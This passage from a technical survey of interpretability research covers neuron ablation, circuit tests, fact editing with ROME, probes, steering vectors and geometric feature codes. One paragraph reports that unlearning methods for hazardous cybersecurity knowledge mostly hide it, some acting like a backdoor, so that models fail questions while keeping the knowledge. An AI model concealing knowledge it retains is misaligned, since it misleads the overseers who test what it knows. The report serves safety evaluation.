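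This became an early argument against studying single neurons, but overall loss is a poor measure of what a specialised neuron does. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reported in response that removing one unit often did serious damage to a few classes while overall accuracy barely changed. In a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, a drop from 80 to 30 percent accuracy on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. The paper also found that a unit's selectivity predicted the damage to individual classes reasonably well.

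Redundancy is a different problem, because if two units detect the same thing, removing either one does little, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that neither matters. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) attributes the field's conflicting results to its reliance on single-unit ablation, and notes that experiments removing many units together had suggested that selectivity does help. It also points out that ablation shows only whether a trained network uses its selective units, but a network that never learned such units might perform just as well.

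### Keeping a circuit and removing it

More recent studies ablate whole groups of neurons. A circuit is a small part of a network that is supposed to produce a particular behaviour, and researchers can test whether it does by ablating either the circuit or everything else.

Arora and colleagues applied both tests to subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", a model should prefer "have" to "has". Let $m$ be the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. The two measures are

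$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{all}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{m(\text{all but the circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{all}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

Here "nothing" means every unit under study is ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. Suppose the intact model scores the right verb 4 points above the wrong one, and the fully ablated model scores them equally. If the gap is 3.8 points for the circuit alone and 0.2 for the model without the circuit, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

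Keeping only a circuit and removing it are different tests, and a circuit can pass one and fail the other. If either of two neurons can produce a behaviour alone, keeping only one preserves the behaviour, but removing that one changes nothing because the other still produces it. If the behaviour needs three neurons in sequence, removing one destroys it, but keeping only that one doesn't preserve it.

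### Why neuron circuits used to look large

Arora and colleagues studied Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or about 459,000 in total. They found that about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb form, and that about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. They selected the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four patterns and tested them on 40 new pairs.

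Earlier comparisons had favoured the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) over neurons. An SAE is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Arora and colleagues changed two things about the comparison and found that neurons were about as good as SAE features on this task.

The first was which numbers to count as neurons. Earlier circuit studies had used the outputs of the MLP block, after the matrix $W_2$ has brought the activations back to the width of the residual stream. Those 4,096 coordinates are not neurons, and each neuron generally writes to all of them, so preserving even one neuron's contribution could mean keeping most of the coordinates. When Arora and colleagues used the activations before $W_2$, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. This fits the argument in the first section that MLP neurons have meaningful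 axes and the residual stream mostly doesn't.

The second change was in how researchers search for the circuit. Testing every neuron by ablation would take about 459,000 runs for each prompt, so they estimate each neuron's effect from gradients. A gradient gives the effect of a very small change in the neuron's activation, which can differ considerably from the effect of a large one. The usual method, integrated gradients, therefore averages the gradient over several steps between the neuron's activation on one sentence ("The parent") and its activation on the other ("The parents"), then multiplies that average by the total change. The estimates can be noisy in deep models.

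RelP, the replacement, holds parts of the model fixed at the values they take on the current input, such as the attention pattern. What remains is simple enough for a single gradient calculation. One correction is necessary because a gated MLP block multiplies two quantities that both depend on the stream. For a product $a = xy$,

$$x\frac{\partial a}{\partial x} + y\frac{\partial a}{\partial y} = 2xy = 2a$$

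so the simple estimate counts the product twice. Without correction, a path through ten such blocks would receive 1,024 times its proper credit. RelP divides by two at each product.

With integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features, but with RelP the difference disappeared. The final tests always used the original, unsimplified model, so an overly favourable estimate could not have made a bad circuit pass, but a poor estimate can make researchers miss a good one. The size of a published circuit is therefore an upper limit on how many neurons the behaviour needs, and some of the earlier evidence against neurons reflected poor searches.

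Arora and colleagues found the same advantage for MLP activations over outputs in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. But a small set of neurons can still have complicated connections. When the researchers started with the top 1,000 neurons and removed connections instead of neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to exceed 80 percent faithfulness.

### What the task leaves out

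The agreement test compares only two forms of one verb, so a circuit could score perfectly even if the ablated model gave some third word a far higher probability than either. Mean ablation also preserves whatever the test sentences have in common. If every sentence leads up to a verb, the average activations still carry the information that a verb comes next, and the circuit only has to supply whether it is singular or plural. MLP activations remained the most compact choice with zero ablation, so the comparison between methods doesn't depend on the information that mean ablation preserves. The count of 200 neurons, however, applies only to this narrow task.

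Two-step questions show more clearly what neurons contribute to reasoning. Arora and colleagues traced 257 neurons that influenced the chat version of Llama's answer to "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the strength of any group except the "state" group altered the top answer. For most of 50 such questions, rescaling one neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

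This is strong evidence that some single neurons matter for the reason their labels suggest. The other 234 neurons in the Dallas circuit may be harder to understand, since the researchers chose these 23 partly because they were easy to understand.

### Neurons that can replace one another

Choosing the tasks in advance might also favour behaviours that need few neurons. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead looked for groups of neurons that repeatedly influenced the same predictions of Llama 3.1 8B across ten million prompts. They then tested each group on new prompts by ablating it, and separately by ablating the other MLP neurons in the same layers.

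They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. If a model had been certain of one word, a divergence of 0.7 would mean it now gave that word a probability of about one half. A group passed if removing it caused a divergence of at least 0.7 and keeping it held the divergence to at most 0.2.

One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Removing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99, and the model continued "Diagnostic services play an" with "crucial". Removing six random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. Keeping only the original six, plus four neurons that are influential on a large share of prompts, gave a median divergence of 0.053, though the six layers contain 86,016 neurons.

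No single one of these neurons is necessary. On 100 prompts where the group passed its tests, Shilov and colleagues tried all 64 combinations of the six. Some of the results were:

| Members of the group kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All but those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All but those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
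| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 can perform most of the six-neuron group's function alone, yet removing it from the full group has almost no effect. Ablating one neuron at a time would have made all six seem unimportant. Similar redundancy could also explain why some selective units seemed unimportant in 2018.

Other groups have little redundancy. In one that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. So when removing a neuron has no effect, researchers must also remove others to tell whether it is useless or has a substitute.

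The effects of ablations also aren't additive. Removing all the neurons in the six "an" layers except the four influential ones gave a median divergence of 3.15, less than the divergence from removing only the group of six. This may be because, without that group, the remaining neurons in those layers push the prediction toward the wrong words, and ablating them stops this.

Three of the four neurons that stayed on are among 12 that Arora and colleagues left out of their traced circuits by hand, because those 12 were active on every dataset. Leaving such neurons out makes it easier to see what is specific to a task. But the network may depend on them heavily, so a circuit that passes the test while they stay on is not quite the whole mechanism.

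### How much of the model small groups explain

Groups of up to 128 neurons passed all the tests on 10.3 percent of new prompts for at least one layer. The figure fell to 8.7 percent when a group had to account for four layers at once, and to 3.3 percent for twelve layers. In a smaller experiment, real groups covered 9.9 percent of prompts and groups with shuffled members covered 2.9 percent, so the result is well above chance, although the chance level is not negligible.

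Even on a covered prompt, the group explains only what certain layers contribute to the prediction. Predictions on the other 90 percent of prompts might rely on larger groups or on patterns spread over many neurons. But the search could also have missed small groups, because it examined only the last token of each prompt and assigned each neuron to only one group per pass. Shilov and colleagues speculate that networks use small groups for common tasks that require exact answers, though they acknowledge that common tasks are also easier for their method to find.

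According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), 28 neurons account for most of what the MLP block in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B contributes to addition. The intact model answered 95 percent of the test problems correctly, and it still answered 86 percent correctly when the researchers ablated all the other neurons in the block. The ablated model's errors were mostly with larger numbers, which suggests that the set was missing some relevant neurons. Nearly all the neurons that the model uses to add hours, weekdays and months belong to the same set. This is good evidence for a reusable mechanism, although the researchers left the rest of the model intact, including the MLP blocks in the other 31 layers.

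### How many neurons each token needs

Researchers can also turn off the weakest neurons on each token of ordinary text and measure how much worse the model's predictions become, which requires no circuits or tasks. Tigges and colleagues did this with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the mixture-of-experts model from the previous section. Of the 4,096 neurons in the experts (MLP blocks) that the router chose in a layer, they kept the 320 with the strongest activations. Turning off the other 92.2 percent caused the 2.9 percent rise in loss mentioned in that section.

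If the original loss was 2, this increase would lower the probability of the correct token by about 6 percent on a typical token. That average drop is modest, but the damage could be concentrated in a few tokens, as it was in certain image classes. If the whole increase in loss came from 1 percent of the tokens, the probability of the correct token would be several hundred times lower than before in those cases.

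In November 2026, inneratom-ai replied with measurements of 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Instead of fixing the share of neurons to keep, the study fixed the rise in loss at the same 2.9 percent and asked how many neurons each model needed. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. All four families of dense models, which have no router, showed the same pattern:

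| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A larger model uses a smaller share of its neurons on any one token, which supports the view that neurons specialise. But it uses more neurons in total, so a full account of one prediction is longer, even if each neuron becomes easier to describe.

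The reply also questioned how Tigges and colleagues counted neurons. They left their model's shared expert, which processes every token, intact but didn't include its neurons in the total. With those neurons included, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons, not 7.8 percent. This implies that the shared expert has roughly 500 neurons in each layer, more than the 320 kept across all the chosen experts. When inneratom-ai ranked the shared expert's neurons together with the rest, 12 percent were enough for the same loss, so much of the shared expert could be removed too.

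Twelve percent is well below the 21.5 percent for the largest Gemma 3 model. But the router had already ruled out most of the experts before the count, and the way it sorts tokens may also make neurons look more selective, as the previous section described. A low share in this model is therefore weaker evidence about neurons in general than the same share in a dense model.

Both studies ranked neurons by activation strength, which is only a rough guide to importance. The groups that Shilov and colleagues found using strength alone explained 2.7 percent of prompts, compared with 9.9 percent when they also used gradients. *Darkness Visible* (2026), a study of the last MLP block in a 12-layer language model, found that one set of neurons was six times as important as another set that produced larger outputs. With a better ranking, models might need many fewer neurons for the same loss.

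The counts of 200 neurons for verb agreement and 286,000 for one token of text conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different tests. The 200 neurons preserve a single preference between two words when all the others are set to their averages. In the other test, the remaining neurons are set to zero, and the 286,000 preserve nearly all of the model's predictions. Applying both methods to the same model and text would show how much each difference contributes to the gap.

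### Where a fact seems to be

Stored facts are a harder case, because researchers want to change them as well as find them. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing, which restores activations instead of removing them as ablation does. They gave a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded all its activations. They then added noise to "The Space Needle" so that the model no longer answered "Seattle", and ran the noisy prompt again while restoring the original activations one place at a time. If restoring the activations at one place brings back "Seattle", they carry enough information to recover the answer.

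MLP blocks in the middle layers stood out, at the last token of the subject's name. Meng and colleagues concluded that these blocks retrieve facts about the subject, and they tested the idea by editing one of them. Suppose the neurons of the block have activations $k$ when the model reads "Eiffel Tower", so that the block outputs $W_2 k$. To make it output a new vector $v^*$ that leads to "Rome" instead of "Paris", one can change the matrix to

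$$W_2' = W_2 + \frac{(v^* - W_2 k)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

Multiplying $W_2'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v^*$. For another subject with activations $k'$, the output changes in proportion to the dot product $k^\top k'$, so the edit affects subjects with similar activations most. To limit this side effect, the published method, ROME, also accounts for which activations are common in ordinary text. Its edits often worked for rephrased prompts too, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the facts were stored.

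This kind of edit is confined to one layer, but within that layer it adjusts the output weights of every neuron that is active on the subject, which could be thousands. So even a perfectly successful edit would not show whether the fact has a local or a distributed code within the block.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues then tested whether tracing shows where to edit, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They compared the tracing result for each fact at each layer with the success of an edit there, and found almost no relationship. The choice of layer predicted an edit's success much better than the tracing result did. Edits could work well in layers where tracing found no sign that the model stored the fact.

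The formula above makes this less surprising. An edit can work without finding or removing the old fact, as long as the activations at the edited layer identify the subject and the edit adds a strong enough push toward the new answer. This is possible at many layers because later layers add to the residual stream rather than replace it. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can control the answer, but not that the original fact was stored there.

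Tracing has the opposite limitation. It shows that restoring activations is enough to recover the answer in a damaged run, but those activations might only identify the Space Needle, while later layers retrieve the fact about it. A fair test would check whether removing the supposed store makes the model forget that fact but keep its other knowledge about the subject.

### Facts spread over related neurons

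Later studies found that several parts of a model usually contribute to recalling a fact. In *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), Chughtai and colleagues described several mechanisms that are each too weak to produce the right answer reliably but together favour it. For a question about the country that contains the Colosseum, some parts might promote anything related to the Colosseum while others promote the names of countries, and both would promote Italy.

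*Darkness Visible* adds that a block can affect the answer without retrieving the fact. In a test on 160 factual prompts in 15 categories, the last block's neurons were restored one after another, starting with those that contributed most. The block mainly strengthened answers that earlier layers had already prepared. Ablating it could still make the model get a fact wrong, so a wrong answer after an ablation doesn't prove that the ablated neurons stored the fact. The result is compatible with retrieval in the middle layers, since the last block receives an almost finished prediction.

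Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to change before a model gets a fact wrong, which agrees with the older view that facts are distributed. But those neurons generally represented related concepts, and the model recalled the fact through several paths that a researcher could interpret.

This finding supports only one of the two ways a fact can be distributed. Shone and Dunlap's facts fit Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's definition of a distributed representation, because each fact involves many neurons and even the "John" neuron described earlier contributes to at least two facts. But that neuron contributes the same meaning each time, which is much more like the compositional code for coloured shapes than the dense one.

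Many neurons must be changed perhaps because each supplies a small part of the answer, or perhaps because several paths can each supply all of it. Testing combinations of neurons, as Shilov and colleagues did for "an", would distinguish these explanations. Their results provide little evidence about factual recall, because retrieval and computation together, including arithmetic and copying from the prompt, made up only 2.9 percent of the prompts that their classified groups explained.

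The distinction matters for removing dangerous knowledge. If a fact has several complete paths, blocking only the one that researchers tested leaves the others usable. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous information about cybersecurity, and found that most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Some worked like a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the model's behaviour when particular inputs trigger it. Such a model fails questions about the hidden knowledge even though it still has it, so wrong answers don't show that the facts have left its weights.

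## Whether concepts are directions: probes and steering

The neurons that help recall a fact all write to the residual stream, where their contributions add up. A concept could therefore depend on hundreds of neurons and still occupy a single direction in the stream. If the linear representation hypothesis is right, networks store concepts this way. A researcher could then read a concept with one weighted sum and change it by adding one vector, without knowing which neurons are involved.

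Olah (2024) set out the hypothesis in two parts, which *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) quotes. First, features combine by addition, so the vector for informal French is the vector for "informal" plus the vector for "French". Second, a feature's strength is its length along the direction, so if a text probably refers to Monday but leaves some doubt, the network should add a shorter "Monday" vector.

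The weak form of the hypothesis is that some features are linear, and the strong form is that all of them are. Hardly anyone disputes the weak form, but a single counterexample refutes the strong one. Most practical uses need something in between, namely that the particular feature a researcher cares about is linear.

### Directions at the last layer

A language model's final step is simple enough to study with algebra. The model turns the text so far into a vector $\lambda$, each possible next word $y$ has a learned vector $\gamma(y)$, and the probability of $y$ is proportional to $\exp(\lambda^\top\gamma(y))$. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are then

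$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = \lambda^\top\big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

Suppose the difference between "queen" and "king" points the same way as the difference between "woman" and "man", and likewise for every other such pair. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) proved that this shared direction then measures gender in any text. They also proved a matching result for control: adding a suitable vector to $\lambda$ changes the odds of "queen" against "king" without affecting unrelated choices, such as English against French.

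They tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters. For each word pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether the held-out pair followed it. For 26 concepts, the held-out pairs followed the direction much more closely than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. Steering also worked. After "Long live the", the model's most likely word was "king". Adding a small amount of the gender vector changed it to "Queen", and larger amounts pushed "king" out of the five most likely words.

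This is good evidence for the weak claim, but it comes from the end of the model, where linearity is least surprising because the last step is a weighted sum by design. More than half of the concepts also concerned word form, such as plurals and verb endings. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* that, in a simplified model of text, learning next-word probabilities produces linear representations whatever the network's architecture. Neither result settles how the middle layers represent concepts.

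Park and colleagues also showed that the training loss doesn't determine the angles between these directions. Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and every $\lambda$ by the inverse of $A^\top$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. For example, one such matrix keeps $(1,0)$ fixed and turns $(0,1)$ into $(1,1)$, so two concepts that were at right angles are 45 degrees apart in a model that behaves identically. A small angle between two word directions is therefore weak evidence that the model treats the concepts as similar. Park and colleagues measured angles after rescaling the space using the covariance of the word vectors, and found that most unrelated concepts were then nearly perpendicular.

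### What a probe proves

To train a linear probe, a researcher collects inputs with and without some property and records one layer's activations $h$ for each. An optimiser then finds weights $w$ and a bias $b$ for which $w^\top h + b$ predicts the property, and the researcher tests the probe on new inputs. If it succeeds, a weighted sum can recover the property from that layer. A failed probe is less conclusive, because interference can ruin a linear readout of features that the next layer can easily use.

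A probe for French will partly measure gender if the French training texts are disproportionately about men, just as the probe for redness detected roundness. A direction built from word pairs such as "king" and "roi" avoids this, because the two words differ in language but not in gender.

Even a nearly perfect probe doesn't show that the network uses the property. GPT-2 arranges the days of the week in a circle that researchers can read off. Yet *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-2 solved only eight of 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Random guessing among the seven days would solve seven on average.

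### What a steering vector proves

The simplest steering vector is the difference between two average activations. For example, a researcher subtracts the average activation on neutral responses from the average on cheerful ones, multiplies the result by a chosen strength, and adds it to the residual stream while the model generates text. Alternatively, an optimiser can search for a vector that makes the desired responses most likely.

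Steering with a difference of averages often fails, and *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) traces this to behaviours that have no coherent direction. Steering worked better when the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed the same way. Suppose there are many pairs, each difference has length 1, and any two differences have a cosine similarity of $c$. Their average then has length $\sqrt{c}$ and a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{c}$ with each difference. The average therefore represents the differences well when $c = 0.81$, where its similarity to each is 0.9, but poorly when $c = 0.04$, where the similarity is only 0.2.

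The idea that strength is length also needs qualifying, because adding a vector to the stream changes both the stream's direction and its length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* attributes most of the difference between steering methods to how they combine these two effects. Blocks usually rescale the stream to a standard length before reading it. Suppose the stream's vector has length 10 and we add a perpendicular vector of length 5. After rescaling to length 1, the new component is 0.45 and the original content is 0.89. If we add a vector of length 20 instead, the new component is 0.89 and the original content is 0.45. Making the added vector four times as long therefore only doubles the new component, and it halves the original content. This is why strong steering can damage a model's writing even when the direction is right.

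Successful steering shows that the vector can control the behaviour, but not that the network normally uses it to do so. Similarly, ROME's successful edits didn't show where a fact was stored.

### Weekdays on a circle

Some features seem to need more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. A map position is reducible because latitude and longitude are roughly independent. The days of the week, represented as points on a circle, form an irreducible feature because knowing a point's horizontal position limits its vertical position to at most two values.

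Engels and colleagues found such circles for weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They also tested models on problems that ask which day or month falls a given number of steps after a starting one. Mistral solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. In both models, the researchers moved the activation for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole layer. The position on the circle is therefore enough for the model to identify the starting day.

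*Arithmetic in the Wild* found that Llama 3.1 8B answers month questions by ordinary addition rather than by moving around the circle. For "six months after August", it computes 6 + 8 = 14 in layer 18 and later converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation into a plain addition problem, the model often answered 14. Sums of 3 and 15 would be the same point on a twelve-month circle, but the copied activations made the model give different numbers for them. For month questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copied activation still gave the right sum 63 percent of the time.

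These results are consistent if the circle represents the starting day or month and, in later layers, the answer, while the calculation uses a different representation. That representation also contains circles, but with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than weeks or years.

Researchers also disagree about the space between the days. Engels and colleagues saw Mistral's representation of "very early on Monday" shift toward Sunday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, moved activations along a curve fitted through such points and found that distances along it matched changes in the model's output. They argue that researchers should look for the right geometry rather than the right direction.

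Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found little sign that Llama 3.1 8B represents points between the days. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and an irrelevant phrase like "very rainy" moved it about as much. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push outside the plane of the circle, along the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. The smooth steering that Wurgaft and colleagues reported appeared only near the output. At layer 2, steering barely changed the model's behaviour near each day, but changed it abruptly between days.

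The same experiments directly test both parts of the linear hypothesis. With prompts like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", greater uncertainty moved the activation toward the centre along one day's spoke, as the hypothesis predicts for strength. At an even split, the activation was 21 to 27 percent closer to the centre than with no uncertainty. The hypothesis also predicts that the network would represent an even split by adding half of "Monday" to half of "Tuesday", which would put the activation between the two spokes, but the activations mostly stayed near one or the other.

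Addition worked better for combining a day with its context. In tens of thousands of web page excerpts, the preceding words shifted all seven days by roughly the same vector. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shift, the scatter around each day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. Weekdays are discrete, though, so the empty space between them is weak evidence about colours or other continuous properties.

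### Counting characters on a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model must track a quantity with many values, the number of characters in the current line. It must then compare that count with the length of earlier lines and determine whether the next word will fit. For example, a line with about seven characters left has room for "tin" but not for "aluminum".

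The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of their variance. A linear probe still predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, for the same reason that height alone tells you how far up a spiral staircase someone has climbed. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the count lies along a single direction. Ten learned features divide the curve into overlapping stretches, with one most active at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65.

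Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the curve. Removing the curve's six dimensions from an early layer affected the model's predictions much more when the next token was a line break. Changing the count within those dimensions changed whether the model broke the line.

A single direction would represent these counts poorly. Neighbouring counts need some minimum distance between them to remain distinguishable despite noise, so the vector for 150 would have to be about 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Rescaling the stream would then squeeze the large counts together. On a curve, all the vectors can have similar lengths and still be well separated.

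The extra dimensions also let an attention head compare the current count with the line width. The head rotates the curve for the count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the match strongest just before the line is full. With one dimension, the head could only multiply the two numbers, and the product would keep growing without marking a boundary.

Researchers can easily become too confident that such shapes fit. In another model, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found that a helix explained 69 percent of the variation for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18 percent when the range extended to 300.

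Six dimensions are still a small part of a residual stream, and weighted sums can extract them. Engels and colleagues therefore consider the circles they found linear in that each lies in a small flat subspace, and non-linear only in that each needs more than one dimension. Circles and curves show that not every feature is a single direction, but features could still occupy small subspaces and combine by addition.

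### Codes by magnitude

A clearer exception comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a running vector. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained them to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. The smallest networks gave each symbol the same direction wherever it occurred and marked its position by magnitude. In a simplified version, the sequence A, B, C becomes

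$$h = e_A + 0.1\,e_B + 0.01\,e_C$$

where $e_A$ is the vector for A, and so on. The network outputs A because it dominates, subtracts it, and finds that B now dominates. The researchers call this an onion representation, since the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. Probes that tried to decode the whole sequence at once failed, including non-linear ones.

The researchers tested the idea by trying to replace one token in the stored sequence with another. They either changed a separate linear subspace for each position or swapped symbol vectors at the appropriate magnitude.

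| Units in the network | Accuracy with linear subspaces | Accuracy with magnitudes |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 94% |

In the small networks, length encodes position rather than strength, which contradicts the strong form of the hypothesis. The onion code needs only 30 directions for 30 symbols in nine positions, instead of 270. But it only suits sequences that the network recalls in order. The larger networks gave each position its own subspace. Csordás and colleagues suspect that the pressure to compress could produce similar codes in large language models, but they didn't test this.

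The bottom rows show that an intervention can succeed even when it is based on the wrong description of the code. Replacing tokens by magnitude worked over 90 percent of the time even in networks that had separate linear subspaces, probably because it could approximate their pattern closely enough.

### Four behaviours from one direction

Hewitt made a similar point in November 2026 with experiments on ordinary language models. Using gradient descent, Hewitt found a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours, such as writing in a negative tone, at four different strengths. Each strength produced only its own behaviour, so increasing the strength changed the behaviour instead of intensifying it. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steered for one task but, when added together, steered for an unrelated third task.

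A few ReLU neurons are enough to show how this can happen. Let $x$ be the distance along a direction, and combine three neurons as

$$\text{ReLU}(x-1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-2) + \text{ReLU}(x-3)$$

The result is zero up to $x = 1$, rises to 1 at $x = 2$, and returns to zero from $x = 3$ onward. Four such groups, centred at different distances, would respond to four strengths of the same vector. The sum of two vectors can also have an effect that neither has alone, as in the neuron described earlier that computes a logical AND.

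The results are therefore compatible with a network that stores its own features linearly and processes them non-linearly. They still undermine the common inference that if steering with a vector produces a negative tone, the vector must be the network's direction for negativity. By that reasoning, Hewitt's vector would be the network's direction for four unrelated things.

One objection is that an optimiser can find vectors that no real text would produce, so these vectors needn't correspond to features. Hewitt replies that differences of averages and directions from sparse autoencoders are no more natural. Averages in a space with thousands of dimensions are odd objects too, and optimised vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text. Hewitt asks anyone who thinks naturalness matters to define it and show that the definition excludes these examples, but accepts that such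 a definition may exist and some directions may be truly linear.

The reply is convincing as a warning about steering, but better steering is poor evidence that a vector is natural. An optimiser can exploit any response the network has, including responses that ordinary text never triggers. A useful test would measure how far activations on ordinary text extend along Hewitt's vector. If they never reach three of the four strengths, the behaviours at those strengths are weak evidence about the network's own code. The objection fails if ordinary activations reach all four strengths and the same behaviours follow.

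High sensitivity to small changes might also be a sign that a vector is unnatural. In the weekday experiments, small changes to an activation had the least effect near the seven days, where real activations lie. Gupta and colleagues caution that researchers don't yet know how reliable this sign is.

### One direction, many neurons

How local a concept looks depends on which changes to a network one ignores. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the related point that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as the same. Any invertible linear map turns a direction into another direction, but even a rotation generally turns a single neuron's axis into a mixture of many neurons' axes. The claim that a concept has a direction is therefore much weaker than the claim that it has a neuron, and should be true more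 often.

Claude represents the character count as a curve in six dimensions of the residual stream. Five attention heads in the first layer each write almost along a straight line, and only the sum of their outputs forms a curve. Together they predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, which rises to 0.97 with eleven heads over two layers.

When Llama adds numbers, the computation is less spread out. The 28 neurons described earlier fall into separate clusters, and each cluster writes to the plane of one circle, such as the one with period 10. A handful of neurons together compute the position on each plane, which a researcher could not learn from the plane alone. Studying a single neuron would reveal only part of that position.

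Shone and Dunlap's finding that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers helps to connect the two descriptions. Along a stream direction $u$, an MLP block adds

$$\sum_i a_i\,(w_i^\top u)$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is its fixed output vector. One large term and a thousand small ones can give the same total, so no probe or steering experiment on the stream alone can tell them apart. To find out, a researcher has to measure the terms, and ablate the neurons that contribute most.

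## Dictionaries of features learned from activations and weights

A researcher who trains a probe or a steering vector has to name a concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions without a list of concepts. Researchers run a large amount of text through a model, record one layer's activation vector $x$ for each token, and train the SAE to rebuild each vector from a few entries in its learned list of directions, the dictionary. Training repeats these steps:

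1. An encoder computes a strength for each dictionary entry, $f_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i^\top (x - b) + c_i)$, where the pattern $e_i$ and the biases $b$ and $c_i$ are learned. The ReLU sets most strengths to zero.
2. A decoder adds up the directions $d_i$ of the remaining entries to get $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$.
3. The loss compares this sum with the original vector and adds a penalty on the strengths.
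4. The training algorithm changes all the patterns, directions and biases slightly to lower the loss.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* used the loss

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term measures reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, which the researcher chooses. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because otherwise halving every strength and doubling the length of every $d_i$ would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

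Suppose a single entry of length 1 is enough to reconstruct $x$, and $x$ extends a distance $s$ along it. The loss $(s-f)^2 + \lambda f$ is lowest at $f = s - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $s$ is less than $\lambda/2$. So the penalty removes weak entries, but it also shrinks strong ones by $\lambda/2$. Some newer SAEs enforce sparsity directly. For example, a TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ strongest entries on each token.

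### Why SAEs seemed to confirm superposition

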